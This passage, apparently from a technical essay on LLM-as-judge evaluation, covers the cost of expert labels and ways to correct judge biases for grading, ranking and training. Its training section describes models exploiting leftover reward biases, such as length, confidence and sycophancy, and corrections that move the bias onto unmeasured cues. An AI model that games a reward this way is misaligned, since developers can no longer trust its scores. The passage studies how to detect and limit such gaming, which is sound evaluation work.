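Expert labels also take a lot of time to collect. For a judge that is right 80% of the time, 400 labelled pairs give an accuracy estimate with a margin of error of about 4 percentage points, and reducing that to 1 point takes about 6,100 pairs. If three experts each spend five minutes on a pair, even 400 pairs take 100 hours of expert time.

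As in frame-of-reference training, the judge also inherits any bias in the standard, and this doesn't show up in its measured accuracy. Nor do biases that cancel out on the labelled answers, though they may not cancel out on others. So even when accuracy is the goal, measuring each bias before and after each correction helps explain why a judge is wrong.

### Grading, ranking and training

When judges grade answers, the level of the scores matters as well as their order, so it is hard to do without a trusted standard. A few hundred expert-graded answers can show whether the judge is too generous, and a regression fitted to them can correct for several cues together. If many judges share the work, a many-facet Rasch model can put them on one scale, and the expert grades can set the level of that scale.

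For ranking, a judge's overall severity cancels out, and most of the difficulty is in close comparisons. Averaging over both orders of the answers is easy and safe to do as a separate correction. Length and formatting overlap so much that they should be corrected together in one regression. Evaluators should be more cautious about correcting for cues that may reflect real quality, and could publish the ranking with and without those corrections.

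Training needs the most caution because the model will exploit whatever bias remains. Joint methods are worth the extra effort here, but only if developers check them on the trained model's own answers. *Reward Bias Substitution* proves that the same corrected reward, with identical results on the audit set, can succeed, replace one bias with another, or overcorrect, depending on the starting model. It recommends testing the correction on at least two starting models and measuring length, confidence and sycophancy alongside correctness. A correction that passes these tests could still have shifted the bias to a cue that nobody measured.
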